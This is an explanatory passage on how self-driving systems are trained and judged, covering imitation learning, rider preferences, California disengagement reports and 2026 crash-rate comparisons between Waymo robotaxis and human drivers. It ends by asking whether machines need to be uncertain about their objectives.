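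Developers commonly train networks to imitate recorded human driving, which avoids the need to write an objective. Some then use reinforcement learning in simulation, which does require a reward function, or ask people to compare manoeuvres. But how people drive isn't necessarily how they want to be driven. In one experiment, researchers recorded people driving and later asked them to choose between their own style and more defensive or aggressive ones, without telling them which was theirs. People tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own, and thought the style they preferred was their own.

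Companies may judge whether a car is ready by preparing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators also collect simpler measures. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this measure does not account for how difficult the roads were or how serious the trouble would have been without the disengagement. A company can also improve its figure by having safety drivers intervene less, which may lead to more crashes.

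Crash rates are better evidence, and they now strongly favour Waymo's robotaxis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared the robotaxis with human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers. The human rate is about one crash every 400,000 kilometres, so a reward function that gives 1 per kilometre would need a crash penalty of about 400,000 to require driving that safe.

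Waymo's own figures are more favourable still. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, with larger differences for pedestrians and cyclists. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of roughly 1,030. The company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

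The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Results also differ between cities. The gap is widest in Phoenix, according to Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, while Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, and at that rate only about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has reported.

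Even so, the advantage is large enough to challenge the argument that machines need to be uncertain about their objectives, because Waymo appears to have achieved it without such uncertainty. Driving is probably a favourable case, because almost everyone agrees that a car shouldn't hit people, and engineers can count how often it does. Crash statistics don't show whether a car waited too long for a hesitant pedestrian or frightened a cyclist by passing too closely, and the people involved may want different things in those situations.
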